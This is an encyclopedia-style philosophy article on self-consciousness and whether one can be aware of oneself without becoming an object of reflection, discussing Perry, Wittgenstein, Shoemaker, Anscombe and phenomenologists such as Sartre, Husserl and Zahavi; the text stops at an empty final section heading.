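# Whether self-consciousness requires making oneself an object of reflection

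## What it means to be aware of oneself without making oneself an object

In philosophy, self-consciousness is a person's awareness of herself as herself, including her experiences, her actions, her body and her place in the world. English speakers express it with "I", "me" and "my". Some philosophers hold that it works much like awareness of anything else, except that its object is oneself. Others hold that at least some of it differs in kind, and that a person can be aware of herself without making herself an object of thought or attention.

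A patient tells the dentist "I'm in pain". A shop assistant taking stock says "I'm counting" when a colleague interrupts. A typist stops in the middle of a word and mutters "I've typed the wrong letter". In each of these self-attributions, the speaker takes an experience, an action or an error to be her own. None of the speakers seems to have examined herself first. The patient did not find a pain and then work out whose it was. The typist's case is less clear, because she may have seen the wrong letter on the screen, and in a shared document someone else could have typed it.

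### Being aware of someone who is in fact oneself

A person can see herself, think about herself and even be right about herself without being self-conscious in the relevant sense. The standard example comes from a footnote in the Austrian physicist Ernst Mach's *The Analysis of Sensations* (1886). Tired after a night on the train, Mach climbed into an omnibus just as another man appeared at the far end, and thought that a shabby pedagogue had got in. The man was his own reflection in a large mirror. As a young man, Mach had also taken a strong dislike to a face in the street, then found that it was his own, reflected from two angled mirrors outside a shop. He told these stories to show how poorly people know themselves, since he knew the typical look of his profession better than his own appearance.

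The Danish philosopher Dan Zahavi works in phenomenology, the tradition that studies experience as it is for the person who has it. In *Embodied subjectivity and objectifying self-consciousness*, he retells Mach's omnibus story, with a streetcar in place of the omnibus, to argue that self-consciousness requires more than being aware of someone who is in fact oneself. It must also be apparent to the person that she is the one she is aware of. Mach was aware of someone who was in fact himself as soon as he looked up, but he still lacked something that he gained when he recognised himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* (2017) gives a plainer case, in which someone looks at an old photograph without realising that she is the person in it.

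The philosopher John Perry gave the point its best-known form. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), he recalls following a trail of sugar round a tall supermarket counter, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap. Eventually Perry realized that the sack was in his own cart, and he stopped to rearrange it.

Perry believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and he was that shopper. He stopped when he came to believe something he would put as "I am making a mess". He argues that no other way of referring to himself can replace the "I". The belief that John Perry was making a mess would explain why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which again contains "I". Likewise, if he had thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the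 Mississippi, he would still have had to believe that he was that philosopher. He might also have forgotten that he had shaved and gone to the A&P instead. The description would then have been false of him, but his belief that he was making a mess would still have been true. Words like "I" and "now", whose reference depends on who is speaking and when, are indexicals. Perry calls the "I" in his belief essential because the explanation of his behaviour fails without it.

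Pointing to oneself is not enough either. Perry imagines mirrors at either end of the counter, so that he sees a man with a leaking cart and does not realise that he is looking at a reflection of his own reflection. He points and says, truly, "he is making a mess". He now perceives himself, attends to himself and has a true belief about himself, yet he responds by pushing his cart faster. Perry concludes that what someone believes is distinct from the state in which she believes it. Anyone can believe of John Perry that he is making a mess, but only Perry can believe it by being in the state that people express with "I am making a mess".

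Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, whose 2013 critique the encyclopedia summarises, reject what Perry builds on this, replying that the same thing happens with other people. Someone waiting at an airport for Jones will signal to a man only if she believes that the man is Jones, so explanations of action always depend on how the agent thinks of the people involved, and "I" has no special connection to action. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, still maintains that there are some in the sense he intended. Even if Cappelen and Dever are right about action, thinking of someone who is in fact oneself still differs from thinking of oneself as oneself, and Mach's omnibus case depends only on that difference.

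The stories show that anyone who models self-consciousness on awareness of objects must at least explain how we are aware of ourselves as ourselves, since close attention to the right person is not enough. They do not show that self-consciousness must lack an object. Mach ended up recognising himself in a mirror, where he was an object in plain view.

### What "reflection" can mean

When philosophers say that some self-consciousness comes before reflection, they may have any of three things in mind.

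Reflection can be a second mental act. When a man is asked to describe the pain in his right foot, he considers the pain from one step removed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness*, his self-consciousness is then at least a second-order cognition, a mental state about another mental state. Zahavi likewise describes reflection as a relation between two states, the act of reflecting and the act it reflects on.

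Reflection can also mean using concepts of mental states, such as "believe", "intend" or "see". Peter Carruthers has this sense in mind when he says that a creature reflects when it thinks about, and so conceptualises, its own mental states. The same sense matters in *Transparency and reflection* (Boyle 2020), which holds that reflection transforms implicit self-awareness into explicit self-knowledge. *Comment on Matt Boyle's Transparency and Reflection* (Byrne 2025) reports one of Boyle's examples, the step from "this cat is purring" to "I perceive a purring cat". Both thoughts are about the cat, but only the second uses the concept of perceiving. Boyle and Byrne disagree about whether there was any awareness of perceiving before that step.

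Reflection can also be attention turned away from the world and onto one's own experience. Most people mean this kind of reflection when they say they answered without reflecting.

Attending to one's own mental state and applying a concept to it often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A baby with earache presumably attends to the pain but has no concept of pain to apply. The reverse happens in a famous example from the British philosopher Gareth Evans. Someone asks a woman, "Do you think there is going to be a third world war?" She answers by considering armies and governments, as she would if asked whether there will be one. Her reply, "Yes, I think so", applies the concept of thinking to herself while her attention stays on the world. Higher-order theory explains a mental state's being conscious by a further state that represents it, and some of its defenders hold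 that this further state is usually unconscious, so the person does not attend to it.

The patient at the dentist's therefore reflects in one sense and perhaps in no other. She could hardly say "I'm in pain" without the concept of pain, but it does not follow that she had to step back and inspect anything. All three senses involve an act of thought or attention whose topic is one's own experience, action or self, which is the ordinary meaning of "reflection".

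### What "object" can mean

The word "object" is even harder to define. In its thinnest sense, an object is anything a person can be aware of, including a number, a mood or an imaginary dragon. It then seems trivial that a person who is aware of herself is an object of her own awareness. Phenomenologists dispute even this, because on their view an experience is aware of itself without being directed at itself.

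In a second, richer sense, an object is something a person picks out and could identify again. Zahavi attributes a version of this sense to Paul Natorp, Edmund Husserl and Jean-Paul Sartre. A coffee cup shows different sides at different times, but the person looking takes it to be the same cup throughout, something more than any one view of it and separate from the person looking. To objectify something in this sense is to be aware of it as distinct from oneself and as something one could identify again. Someone who uses the word this way understandably doubts that basic self-consciousness could have an object, since the object would have to appear as something other than the person who is aware of it.

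The third sense of "object" is the everyday one, a physical thing among other physical things. Quassim Cassam uses this sense in *Self and World* (1997), where he argues that self-consciousness requires awareness of oneself as such a thing. Galen Strawson, who once wrote that the self is a thing as physical as a cow, uses the word more strangely, and later explained that by an object he means something with a strong unity. Zahavi suspects that his disagreement with Strawson is mostly about words.

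Whether someone counts as an object to herself can depend on which sense of "object" is meant. A woman carrying a tray ducks under a low beam without breaking off her conversation. Suppose that she has some awareness of her own height and position. Then she is trivially an object in the thin sense, because she is aware of something of her own. She does not seem to be one in the sense of a thing picked out and identified, because she never singled out a body in the passage and established that it was hers. Whether she is one in the physical sense is harder to say. She moved as a solid thing must to avoid hitting a beam, which helps Cassam's case. Zahavi would answer that the body she ducks with is the one from which she perceives the beam, and that perceiving from a body is not the same as perceiving it as one thing among others. Distinguishing the senses therefore removes part of the disagreement,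 but Cassam and Zahavi still differ over how her own body figures in her awareness as she ducks.

### The existence claim, the ubiquity claim and the elusive self

Two claims need separate treatment. The existence claim is that some first-person self-consciousness does not make the self an object. The ubiquity claim is that every conscious experience includes self-consciousness of this kind. Given that there are conscious experiences, the ubiquity claim implies the existence claim, but the existence claim does not imply the ubiquity claim. The patient might be aware of herself in her pain without making herself an object, yet have no awareness of herself at all while absorbed in a film.

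Millière (2019) takes an intermediate position in *Self in Mind*. He rejects any substantial version of the thesis that all conscious experience must involve self-consciousness, but defends the thesis that ordinary experience happens to involve it, because people ordinarily feel sensations in their own bodies and see things from where they are. He also separates consciousness of one's experience from consciousness of oneself as oneself. Some phenomenologists hold that an experience is aware of itself but deny that any self or ego appears in it, so an argument for that kind of awareness does not by itself show that one is aware of oneself as oneself, as Mach was when he recognised that the pedagogue was himself.

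Treating the two claims as one can make an objection look stronger than it is. Zahavi argues that if self-consciousness required introspective awareness of oneself as a physical object, then infants and many other mammals, which cannot introspect in this way, would have no conscious experience. That conclusion is hard to believe, but it counts against Cassam only if conscious experience always includes self-consciousness. Someone who denies this ubiquity claim can say that infants feel pain but are not yet self-conscious. Carruthers instead ties consciousness to reflection and accepts that animals and children under three have no conscious feelings.

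The existence claim draws on an old idea, that the self slips out of view whenever one tries to look at it. David Hume reported in the eighteenth century that he never caught himself without some perception, and never observed anything but the perception. Natorp argued in 1912 that this is true in principle, because the subject is that to which objects appear, so anyone who starts to think of the subject as an object has stopped thinking of it as the subject.

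Zahavi points out that this elusiveness thesis has two readings. On the strong reading, self-consciousness is never awareness of an object. This is false, because someone who looks in the mirror and realises that she is visibly getting older is aware of an object and, at the same time, aware of herself as herself. On the weak reading, only the most basic form of self-consciousness lacks an object, and every form that has an object depends on that basic form.

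The bathroom mirror case is compatible with the weak reading, and may even support it. Suppose that Mach, puzzled by the pedagogue in the mirror, had lifted his hat and seen the other man do the same. That would have told him who the man was only if he already knew that he himself was lifting his hat, and he could not have learned this from the mirror without first knowing whose reflection it was. Recognising an object as oneself therefore seems to depend on some self-knowledge that was not gained by recognising an object. This is a good reason to think that not all self-knowledge rests on identification, but a weaker reason to think that the remaining knowledge is a kind of experience, let alone one that accompanies every waking moment.

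The same goes for the best-known laboratory measure of self-awareness, the mirror and mark test, which the psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced in 1970. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mirror self-recognition* (2017) describes the evidence as an ability to use a mirror to direct behaviour to parts of the body one could not otherwise see, such as the inside of the mouth. An animal that manages this has recognised an object as itself, but an animal that fails to do so may still have a simpler kind of self-consciousness.

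### Five positions

Philosophers explain remarks like those of the patient, the shop assistant and the typist in five competing ways, and they disagree about the shop assistant in the minute before her colleague interrupts. Those who follow Ludwig Wittgenstein and Sydney Shoemaker look mainly at what she says. When she answers "I'm counting", she does not pick someone out and take that person to be herself, so, on her usual grounds, she cannot be right that someone is counting and wrong only about who. They call this immunity to error through misidentification. They need not take any view of what the minute before was like for her. Phenomenologists hold that she was aware of her counting all along without attending to it, like the man in Sartre's example who is counting his cigarettes and can say so as soon as anyone asks. A third group holds that the awareness lies in the act. On their view,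 to count on purpose, or to judge that there are twelve boxes on the shelf, is already to know in some way that one is doing so, and reflection only puts that knowledge into words.

Cassam and the higher-order theorists hold that self-consciousness requires an object, but they disagree about what the object is. For Cassam it is the assistant herself, a solid body among the shelves, and for higher-order theorists it is her mental state, which a further state represents. The remaining position is that she had no self-consciousness during that minute because her mind was on the boxes, and that the colleague's question produced the awareness she expressed in her answer. Someone who holds this must reject the ubiquity claim but can still accept the existence claim, because the assistant's answer may be first-personal without making her an object.

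## Saying "I" without picking oneself out

In a passage of the *Blue Book* that he dictated to his Cambridge students in early 1934, Wittgenstein distinguishes the use of "I" "as object", as in "my arm is broken", from its use "as subject", as in "I have toothache" or "I think it will rain". After an accident, a man might feel a pain in his arm, see his neighbour's broken arm beside him and think it is his own. To judge that his arm is broken, he has to recognise a particular person, and he can mistake someone else for himself. When he says that he has toothache, he does not recognise anybody, and Wittgenstein thinks it would be nonsense to ask whether he was sure that it was he who had the pain.

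Wittgenstein compares this with pinball. Failing to score is one of the hazards of the game, but getting no balls after putting a penny in the slot is not. Similarly, he thinks nothing would count as noticing a toothache in the ordinary way and being mistaken about who has it. He ends with a more radical suggestion, that someone who complains of pain in the first person is doing something like moaning, and so is not talking about anyone in particular.

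Most readers take Wittgenstein to endorse the distinction. Wiseman (2019), in *The Misidentification of Immunity to Error through Misidentification*, argues that he is warning against it. Wittgenstein writes only that one "can" point to the difference by speaking of recognition. In her view, anyone who does so will soon think that "I" must sometimes stand for something other than a human being, which encourages solipsism, the idea that only one's own experience is real. *Wittgenstein and Immunity to Error Through Misidentification* defends the usual reading. Wittgenstein writes that "there is no question of recognizing a person" in the toothache case, with no sign that he is voicing someone else's mistake. Two pages later he explains how this real feature of the word tempts people to believe in a bodiless self. The text seems to favour the usual reading. Some sympathetic commentators think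 that he soon gave the distinction up, but Child (2018), in *'Two Kinds of Use of "I"'*, argues that its essential point survives in the *Philosophical Investigations*.

Wittgenstein oddly lists "the wind blows my hair about" as a use of "I" as object. A woman who sees windblown hair reflected in a shop window might mistake someone else's hair for her own, but if she feels the wind in her hair, she doesn't need to recognise anyone. Whether she could make this mistake depends on how she finds out that her hair is blowing about, not on whether she is talking about her mind or her body.

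### Shoemaker's argument

Sydney Shoemaker turned Wittgenstein's observation into an argument in a 1968 paper, "Self-Reference and Self-Awareness". Suppose people learned everything they know about themselves by identifying some object as themselves. When a woman sees a figure in a shop window and judges "I look shabby", her judgement rests on two others, that the figure looks shabby and that she is the figure. Like Mach with his hat, she can confirm the second only if she already knows something about herself, for instance that she is raising an arm when the figure raises one.

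If "I am raising my arm" also rested on an identification, she would have to have found an object raising its arm and taken it to be herself. To do that, she would need to know something else about herself that matched something she had found in the object. If that knowledge also rested on an identification, she would need to know something further about herself, and so on without end. But she does recognise herself in shop windows, so she must know something about herself without having identified anything as herself. Philosophers have used a similar regress against the view that consciousness itself depends on reflection.

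The regress would not stop even if each of us had an infallible power of self-recognition that needed no evidence. Wright (2012), in *Reflections on François Recanati's 'Immunity to error through misidentification'*, calls the idea that we have such a power "egregiously confused". An identification joins two ways of thinking of a thing, as in "I am that figure", and "I" is already one of them. However reliable the woman's power of recognition was, she could use it only if she could already think of herself as "I".

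The argument shows that some self-knowledge does not rest on identification, but not which. The woman might know from feeling her arm move that she is raising it, or she might know only that she is trying to raise it. At first Shoemaker allowed only psychological cases, such as being in pain or seeing a canary.

### What the immunity is, exactly

Shoemaker also gave the phenomenon its name. On his definition, a statement "a is F" is open to error through misidentification if the speaker could know that some particular thing is F, and wrongly assert that a is F only because she mistakes that thing for a. Later writers apply the definition to judgements and add that immunity depends on a judgement's grounds. In the now standard version, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a judgement "I am F", made on certain grounds, is immune if and only if one could not both know on those grounds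 that some particular thing is F and judge oneself to be F because one mistook that thing for oneself.

Three sisters are lying tangled together on a sofa. One of them looks down, sees a pair of crossed legs and judges "my legs are crossed", but the legs belong to one of her sisters. She was right that those legs were crossed and wrong only about whose they were. Now suppose she shuts her eyes and makes the same judgement because she feels her legs crossed. She may still be wrong, since her left calf may only be brushing her right knee, but she has not mistaken someone else's crossed legs for her own. If she asked "someone's legs are crossed, but are they mine?" on the basis of that feeling alone, it would be unclear what she was asking.

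Immunity is therefore much weaker than infallibility. A patient who says "I have toothache" may really have a pain in her gum. *Immunity to Error and Subjectivity* (Howell 2007) gives the example of a man who feels a band round his wrist and judges that he is wearing a watch. The band could be a bracelet, but on those grounds he cannot be right that someone is wearing a watch and wrong about who it is.

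In 1999 the philosopher James Pryor described another way to misidentify something. A man smells skunk in his garden and sees several small animals rummaging. He goes closer, sniffs, and decides that the smallest is a skunk. There are skunks in the garden, but that animal is not one of them. Unlike in the case of the sister on the sofa, he never had a particular thing in view that he knew to be F. He knew only that something was F, and he was wrong about which thing it was. Pryor calls this which-misidentification. The test is whether new evidence could destroy a person's reason for thinking that a is F while the same grounds still give them reason to think that something is F. When the man learns that the smallest animal is a cat, the smell is still a good reason to believe that there is a skunk in the garden.

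The philosopher Annalisa Coliva doubts that Pryor has found a new kind of error. She thinks the man does rely on identifying the animal he sees with the animal responsible for the smell, although he knows the second animal only by description. *Which-Object Misidentification* finds a tension in Pryor's account. He holds that any judgement immune to which-misidentification is also immune to Shoemaker's kind of error, but this is hard to maintain unless Shoemaker's kind is a special case of which-misidentification.

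Pryor's test bears on self-consciousness because of a case Shoemaker invented in 1970, in which surgeons transplant part of a brain and the recipient seems to remember, from the inside, things that happened to the donor. She judges "I was in Scotland five years ago", then learns that her apparent memories come from someone else's past. Pryor thinks she could still reasonably conclude that someone was in Scotland, so judgements from memory are open to which-misidentification. Gareth Evans, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), had already denied that memory supplies the neutral information that somebody or other was there. On his view, for the woman to seem to remember being in Scotland just is for it to seem to her that she was there, so if she gives up the judgement that she was there, she can only guess that someone was.

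Coliva offers a persuasive compromise, on which ordinary judgements from memory are immune as far as their grounds go, but not as far as their background assumptions go. People don't reason "I am the person whose past produced this impression, so I was in Scotland". They take the identity for granted, and if they came to doubt it they could not go on trusting the judgement. The same holds for the judgement that one's legs are crossed, since one can imagine nerves wired to another person's limbs. Coliva and Palmira (2024) call this *de facto* immunity in their survey, *Immunity to Error Through Misidentification*. Immunity is logical when no possible circumstances would make the error possible. They report wide agreement that judgements about one's body, location and past are at least *de facto* immune when made in the usual ways. They think introspective judgements such as "I am in pain"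 are the best candidates for logical immunity, against those who cite psychiatric patients' reports of thoughts that are not their own.

### Explaining the immunity

On Shoemaker's own explanation, to be aware in the ordinary way that one feels pain is already to be aware that *oneself* feels it, so one does not also have to identify who feels it. This fits the toothache very well, since there seems to be no standard by which a pain that I feel could turn out to be yours, wherever its causes lie. But it does not explain the crossed legs, which could in principle turn out to be someone else's.

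Evans looked instead at what a piece of knowledge is based on. According to Brinck's *Self-Identification and Self-Reference*, he held that knowledge that a is F depends on identification when it results from knowing that b is F and that a is b. Otherwise it is identification-free. The sister who looks down the sofa reasons, in effect, "those legs are crossed, and they are mine". When she shuts her eyes, she judges that her legs are crossed without having to identify them as hers, so she cannot make a mistake in identifying them.

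Wright defends this as the basis of what he calls the Simple Account, and extends it well beyond "I". In his example, a man in a park mistakes a stranger in an enormous red hat for his Aunt Lillian, and says that his aunt is wearing an extraordinary hat. He could not have made this error through misidentification if he had said only "she is wearing an extraordinary hat". "You are standing very close" is immune in the same way when the speaker can see the other person. Some judgements about particular things must be like this, because they cannot all rest on other such judgements.

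Wright also rejects tracing the immunity to the mind's special knowledge of itself. On that view, "my legs are crossed" might inherit its immunity from "it feels to me as if my legs are crossed". But suppose a blindfolded man takes hold of an arm and says "it feels to me as if your arm is raised". He cannot be wrong about whose experience it is, though the arm may belong to someone other than the person he is addressing. So the immunity of a report of experience does not carry over to a claim about what is experienced.

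The Simple Account describes the judgements that are immune, but François Recanati tries to explain why some ways of finding out need no identification. On his view the experience of crossed legs has a "selfless" content, which represents legs being crossed but not whose they are. The kind of experience determines whose legs they are, since one can feel only one's own legs in that way. No person figures in the content, so the sister cannot have identified the wrong one. Coliva and Palmira object that his explanation does not cover enough cases. "You look lovely today" is immune when the speaker is looking at the person, even though that person clearly figures in the content of what he sees.

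Ismael, in *Immunity to Error as an Artefact of Transition Between Representational Media*, also takes experience to be "egoless", but explains the immunity by what happens when people put experience into thought. Experience is like the Tucson telephone directory, which lists seven-digit numbers without an area code. Anyone copying them into a national directory adds the same area code to each, without checking which city it belongs to, because every number in the book is a Tucson number. Similarly, a person feels only her own pains, so her experience doesn't need to represent whose they are. Thought represents many people and does need to, so she adds "I" when she moves from pain to the thought of pain. She can still go wrong in moving from "I am in pain" to "Jenann Ismael is in pain", if for instance she has lost her memory.

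This explains how "I" can stand for one person among others when nobody has picked that person out, which puzzled Wittgenstein's successors. But Ismael acknowledges that the move into thought brings with it the whole idea of a world containing subjects, and she doubts that anyone could justify that idea from experience without already assuming it.

Coliva and Palmira prefer to start from the rule that "I" refers to the thinker of this very thought. Through introspection a person is in touch with the thought she is having, so the facts that make "I" refer to her also make her the right person to ascribe the thought to. They concede that this relies on disputed claims about introspection. *Errors through misidentification and the specialness of first-person thought* (Coliva and Palmira 2025) introduces a later special issue of *Philosophical Psychology* on the subject. It is still disputed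 whether first-person thought is special. Cappelen and Dever, the critics of Perry's essential indexical, argue that immunity to error through misidentification gives no reason to think so, since it is not confined to "I".

### Anscombe's argument that "I" does not refer

Wittgenstein's remark about moaning suggests a simpler explanation. If "I" does not stand for anyone, nobody can mistake someone else for the person it stands for. Elizabeth Anscombe defended a similar view in "The First Person" (1975) and extended it to every use of the word.

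Anscombe thinks it is circular to explain "I" as the word each person uses to speak of himself. John Smith might read out a will that names John Horatio Auberon Smith without realising that this is his own full name. He would be speaking of himself, but not in the way people do when they say "I". To exclude such cases, "himself" must mean "himself, as himself", and she thinks this can only be explained by way of "I".

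To show that more than a definition is missing, Anscombe imagines people who each have a letter from B to Z on their back and chest, where they cannot see it themselves, and the letter A on the inside of their wrist. They use the letters B to Z to report what others do. Each uses "A" to report his own actions, which he learns about from observation, inference and what others tell him. "A" is then a name that everyone has and uses only for himself, but its users may have no self-consciousness.

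Anscombe's main argument is by elimination. If "I" refers, she supposes, it must work like a name, a description or a demonstrative such as "this", and each of these needs some conception that leads the thinker to the right thing. But a woman floating in a sensory-deprivation tank, anaesthetised and without her memories, can still wonder "How did I get into this mess?" She cannot perceive her body or recall who she is, so the only thing sure to be present to her is whatever is doing the thinking, an immaterial ego of the sort Descartes believed in. Anscombe finds this intolerable and concludes that "I" does not refer. In her view it works more like "it" in "it is raining".

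Her list of candidates is too short. Noonan, in *The First Person and "The First Person"*, follows Evans in grouping "I" with "here" and "now". The woman in the tank could also wonder "is it dark here?" without perceiving the place or having any description of it. For Evans, she is thinking about that place because she is disposed to let whatever she might learn by looking and listening there bear on the question, even though she can't learn anything at the moment. Likewise, she thinks about herself because she would let feelings in her limbs, or returning memories, bear on what she thinks. Noonan adds the rule that whenever a person uses "I", he refers to himself, where "himself" is only the ordinary reflexive. The A-users show that this rule does not explain self-consciousness, but it is enough for "I" to refer.

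"I" also behaves in inferences like a word that refers. If I am in pain and I am the person in the tank, then the person in the tank is in pain. *Referring to Oneself* points out that Anscombe accepts that what someone asserts with "I" is true if and only if it is true of that person. She may have meant less than most readers suppose. *Re-reading Anscombe on 'I'* (2018) interprets her as denying only that "I" refers in one demanding sense, which goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege. Wiseman, in *What am I and What am I doing?*, ties the denial to Anscombe's account of how agents know their own actions. On the usual reading, her argument fails because reference does not always require identification.

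### From "no identification" to "no object"

If "I" does refer to a person, then the patient who says "I have toothache" is thinking about a person, and that person is an object in the thin sense of something one can think about. Evans thought this was easy to miss because "identify" has two meanings. Anyone who thinks about a thing identifies it in the sense that she has that thing, and not something else, in mind. The sense that matters for immunity also requires her to recognise it as a certain thing. Evans suspected that Wittgenstein had wrongly inferred that the speaker has nobody in mind from the fact that she doesn't recognise anybody.

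To illustrate the difficulty, Howell gives the example of someone who looks into an aquarium and says "that is a pink and gold blowfish". The fish may be a piranha, but he cannot know from what he sees that something is a pink and gold blowfish and be wrong only about which thing it is. His judgement is therefore immune, even though it is about as clear a case as there could be of awareness of an object. Howell adds that "that man is confused", said while watching someone struggle with a book, is also immune, although it is about another person. So the immunity of some judgements people make about themselves does not by itself show that they are not objects of their own awareness.

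A defender of Shoemaker can point out that the man at the aquarium has to single the fish out by sight, so "that" refers to nothing if he is hallucinating, whereas the woman in the tank thinks about herself without singling anything out. This is a good reason to believe that a person can have a first-person thought without being presented to herself as an object, but not that she is never presented to herself that way. The sister with her eyes shut feels a pair of legs, solid and arranged in space, and Cassam can say that she is aware of part of a physical object that she feels to be herself. His claim is compatible with the immunity of her judgement, and whether it is true depends on what bodily awareness is like.

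Inferring the absence of an object from immunity therefore requires a further premise about experience. Wittgenstein supplies one when he writes that he can distinguish an intensity and a location in his pain, "but not an owner". Recanati and Ismael build on the same idea. But immunity does not support this premise, because the opposite view explains immunity equally well. If what one feels is already *my pain*, one need not work out whose it is. Moreover, if no self appears in the experience of pain, the experience makes nobody an object, but it is then unclear why it should count as self-consciousness. Ismael herself separates awareness of one's states from awareness of oneself as the one who has them, and on her account thought introduces the one who has them.

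In Evans's view, to think "I am in pain" a woman must understand what it would be for someone else to be in pain, and must be able to think of herself as one person among others, with a location in the world. She need not exercise that ability each time she complains of toothache, but without it she would not be thinking about herself at all. If he is right, first-person thought requires the ability to think of oneself as an object, but not an act of doing so.

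The existence claim still has limited support, since people do make judgements about themselves without first finding an object and taking it to be themselves. This does not support the ubiquity claim, because only judgements can be immune to error through misidentification, and the shop assistant makes no judgement about herself until her colleague interrupts. Whether she was aware of herself while silently counting boxes is a question about her experience.

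## The phenomenological view: experience is aware of itself before reflection

Phenomenologists think that the shop assistant was aware of her counting before anyone asked her. Sartre's version, in *Being and Nothingness* (1943), is a man counting the cigarettes in his case. The man seems to discover a fact about the cigarettes, that there are a dozen, and he may not be thinking about his own counting. But if someone asked what he was doing, he would reply at once, "I am counting". Sartre concludes that the man was conscious of adding up the cigarettes all along, although he did not yet know himself as someone who was counting.

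Sartre calls the man's consciousness of the cigarettes positional, because it posits an object, or sets one before him. His consciousness of the counting is nonpositional, because it does not set the counting before him as another object. In Sartre's view, every positional consciousness of an object is also a nonpositional consciousness of itself. He puts the "of" in consciousness "of" itself in brackets, so that the grammar does not suggest an object. For Sartre, the man has a single consciousness, not one of cigarettes and a fainter one of counting, and being aware of itself is the only way it can exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a similar idea from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who compares consciousness to a source of light that makes itself visible as well as the things around it.

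The philosopher Joseph Schear objects that the man's prompt answer shows only that he could say what he was doing as soon as he needed to, not that he was already aware of it. Phenomenologists therefore need other grounds for their view.

### Living through an experience

Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology, distinguishes living through an experience from perceiving it. When a woman listens to a melody, she perceives the melody but only lives through her hearing of it. Husserl's teacher Franz Brentano had already held that she does not need a separate mental act to be aware of her hearing. But Brentano thought her one act of hearing has two objects, primarily the sound and secondarily the hearing itself. Husserl agreed that there is only one act but denied that the hearing is one of its objects. He thought an experience can be conscious without being the object of any act.

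His reason is that the melody, like any object, is available to everyone in the room. Her hearing of it is not present to her as an object, and only she can live through it.

Someone listening to a melody can turn her attention to her hearing, which then becomes an object. Husserl describes this as directing oneself towards something that was already conscious but unnoticed. Reflection always comes slightly late, because she can only reflect on hearing that has already begun. She can still reflect on what has just passed because, on Husserl's account, each moment of consciousness retains the one before it. This is also how she hears a melody and not a string of separate notes. When she retains the last note, she also retains her hearing of it, and Husserl takes this to be an awareness of her own experience that needs no reflection.

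This view is hard to check by introspection, because a listener who tries to find out whether she was aware of her hearing has already begun to reflect on it. Dieter Henrich, the German philosopher whose Heidelberg seminars revived the subject in the 1960s, accepted this difficulty. He thought philosophers could describe this basic awareness only indirectly, by working out what reflection must presuppose.

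### For-me-ness

In *For-Me-Ness*, Zahavi and Kriegel try to pick out the same feature by comparing seeing an apple with remembering a banana. The two experiences differ in type and in object, but in both cases it is like something *for you* to have the experience. Zahavi and Kriegel call this for-me-ness and hold that every experience has it.

Zahavi and Kriegel hold that for-me-ness is a feature of how things appear to someone, not one of the things that appear. Someone who tastes a lemon and then smells crushed mint will not find an extra sensation of herself in both. She can grasp for-me-ness only by noticing what stays the same while everything else changes, much as she might notice that all her experiences last for some time. Zahavi and Kriegel can therefore agree with Hume that nobody ever catches a self without a perception.

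Zahavi and Kriegel claim that for-me-ness is part of what an experience is like, which goes beyond the truism that every experience happens in somebody. Pain requires someone who has it, just as horse-riding requires a horse, but that would be true even if she were unaware of having it. To bring out for-me-ness, they compare ordinary sight with blindsight, a condition in which people with brain damage respond correctly to things they say they cannot see. A person with blindsight and a person with normal sight may both register the colour and shape of a lemon, but the lemon appears only to the person with normal sight.

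A critic could accept this contrast and explain it more simply by saying that the person with blindsight lacks conscious awareness of the lemon. That leaves open whether the sighted person is also aware of her seeing. Zahavi and Kriegel would probably answer that a lemon cannot appear without appearing to someone, and that this is all they mean by for-me-ness. If so, hardly anyone would deny that experience has for-me-ness, but it would be less clear that for-me-ness should be called self-consciousness. Zahavi and Kriegel themselves say that it does not require a person to think of herself as herself, or to be aware of her states as her own, which is why they can attribute it to animals.

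Kriegel and Zahavi also disagree about whether awareness of one's own experience is awareness of an object. In his own work, Kriegel follows Brentano in holding that a conscious perception of a tone represents both the tone and itself. Awareness of one's perception is then a very unusual and intimate kind of object-awareness. He regards Husserl's alternative as too mysterious to accept except as a last resort. Since he and Zahavi can defend for-me-ness together, for-me-ness alone cannot establish the existence claim.

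### The regress

Phenomenologists also argue indirectly, by trying to show that self-consciousness could not begin with reflection. Zahavi (2007), in *The Heidelberg School and the Limits of Reflection*, traces the view they oppose to John Locke, who described reflection as the mind's turning its view inward on its own operations. On this reflection theory, an experience becomes conscious only when another mental state takes it as its object. The regress argument against the theory has three premises:

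1. A mental state is conscious only if the person who has it is aware of it.
2. She is aware of it only if she has another state that takes it as its object.
3. That other state must itself be conscious.

If the shop assistant consciously sees the twelfth box, these premises imply that she must also have a conscious state directed at her seeing, another directed at that state, and so on without end. Nobody needs infinitely many mental states to see a box, so at least one of the premises is false. Sartre rejects the idea that awareness of a state requires another state. He thinks a consciousness can be conscious of itself because it "does not posit itself as an object".

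Higher-order theorists keep that idea but deny that the further state must be conscious. According to David Rosenthal, the assistant's seeing is conscious because she has a thought about it, but that thought is normally unconscious. It would become conscious only if she had another thought about it, so the series stops after one step.

Phenomenologists concede that this stops the regress, but they object that it leaves consciousness unexplained. If neither the seeing nor the thought is conscious on its own, why should the seeing become conscious because the thought is about it? The objection would be too strong as a general principle, because things often acquire a property by being related to things that lack it. A man becomes an uncle when his sister has a baby, although neither the sister nor the baby is an uncle. But a man can become an uncle without any difference in how things are for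 him, whereas feeling a pain is very different from not feeling it. So it is reasonable to ask higher-order theorists how an unconscious thought could make that difference.

The question applies equally to phenomenologists, who mostly treat the self-awareness of experience as basic. Henrich at first described it as involving no relation, since any relation has at least two terms and he thought this caused the problem. He and his colleague Manfred Frank later accepted that it has several elements, including a person's acquaintance with her experience and the organisation of that experience around an "I". Neither could explain how these elements form a whole, and Henrich concluded that nobody could. Zahavi finds this unsatisfactory. He also points out that if the basic awareness were perfectly simple, it would be hard to see how reflection, which separates the one reflecting from what she reflects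 on, could develop from it.

One can also escape the regress by rejecting its starting point, that we are aware of all our conscious states. Perhaps the assistant's seeing is conscious because it makes her aware of the boxes, whether or not she is aware of seeing them. Frankfurt argues that this is impossible, because an experience we were not aware of having would be unconscious. But someone who disagrees can reply that a state is unconscious only when nothing appears to the person through it, and boxes do appear to the assistant. The regress therefore supports the ubiquity claim only against opponents who accept that starting point, as many higher-order theorists do.

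### The circle

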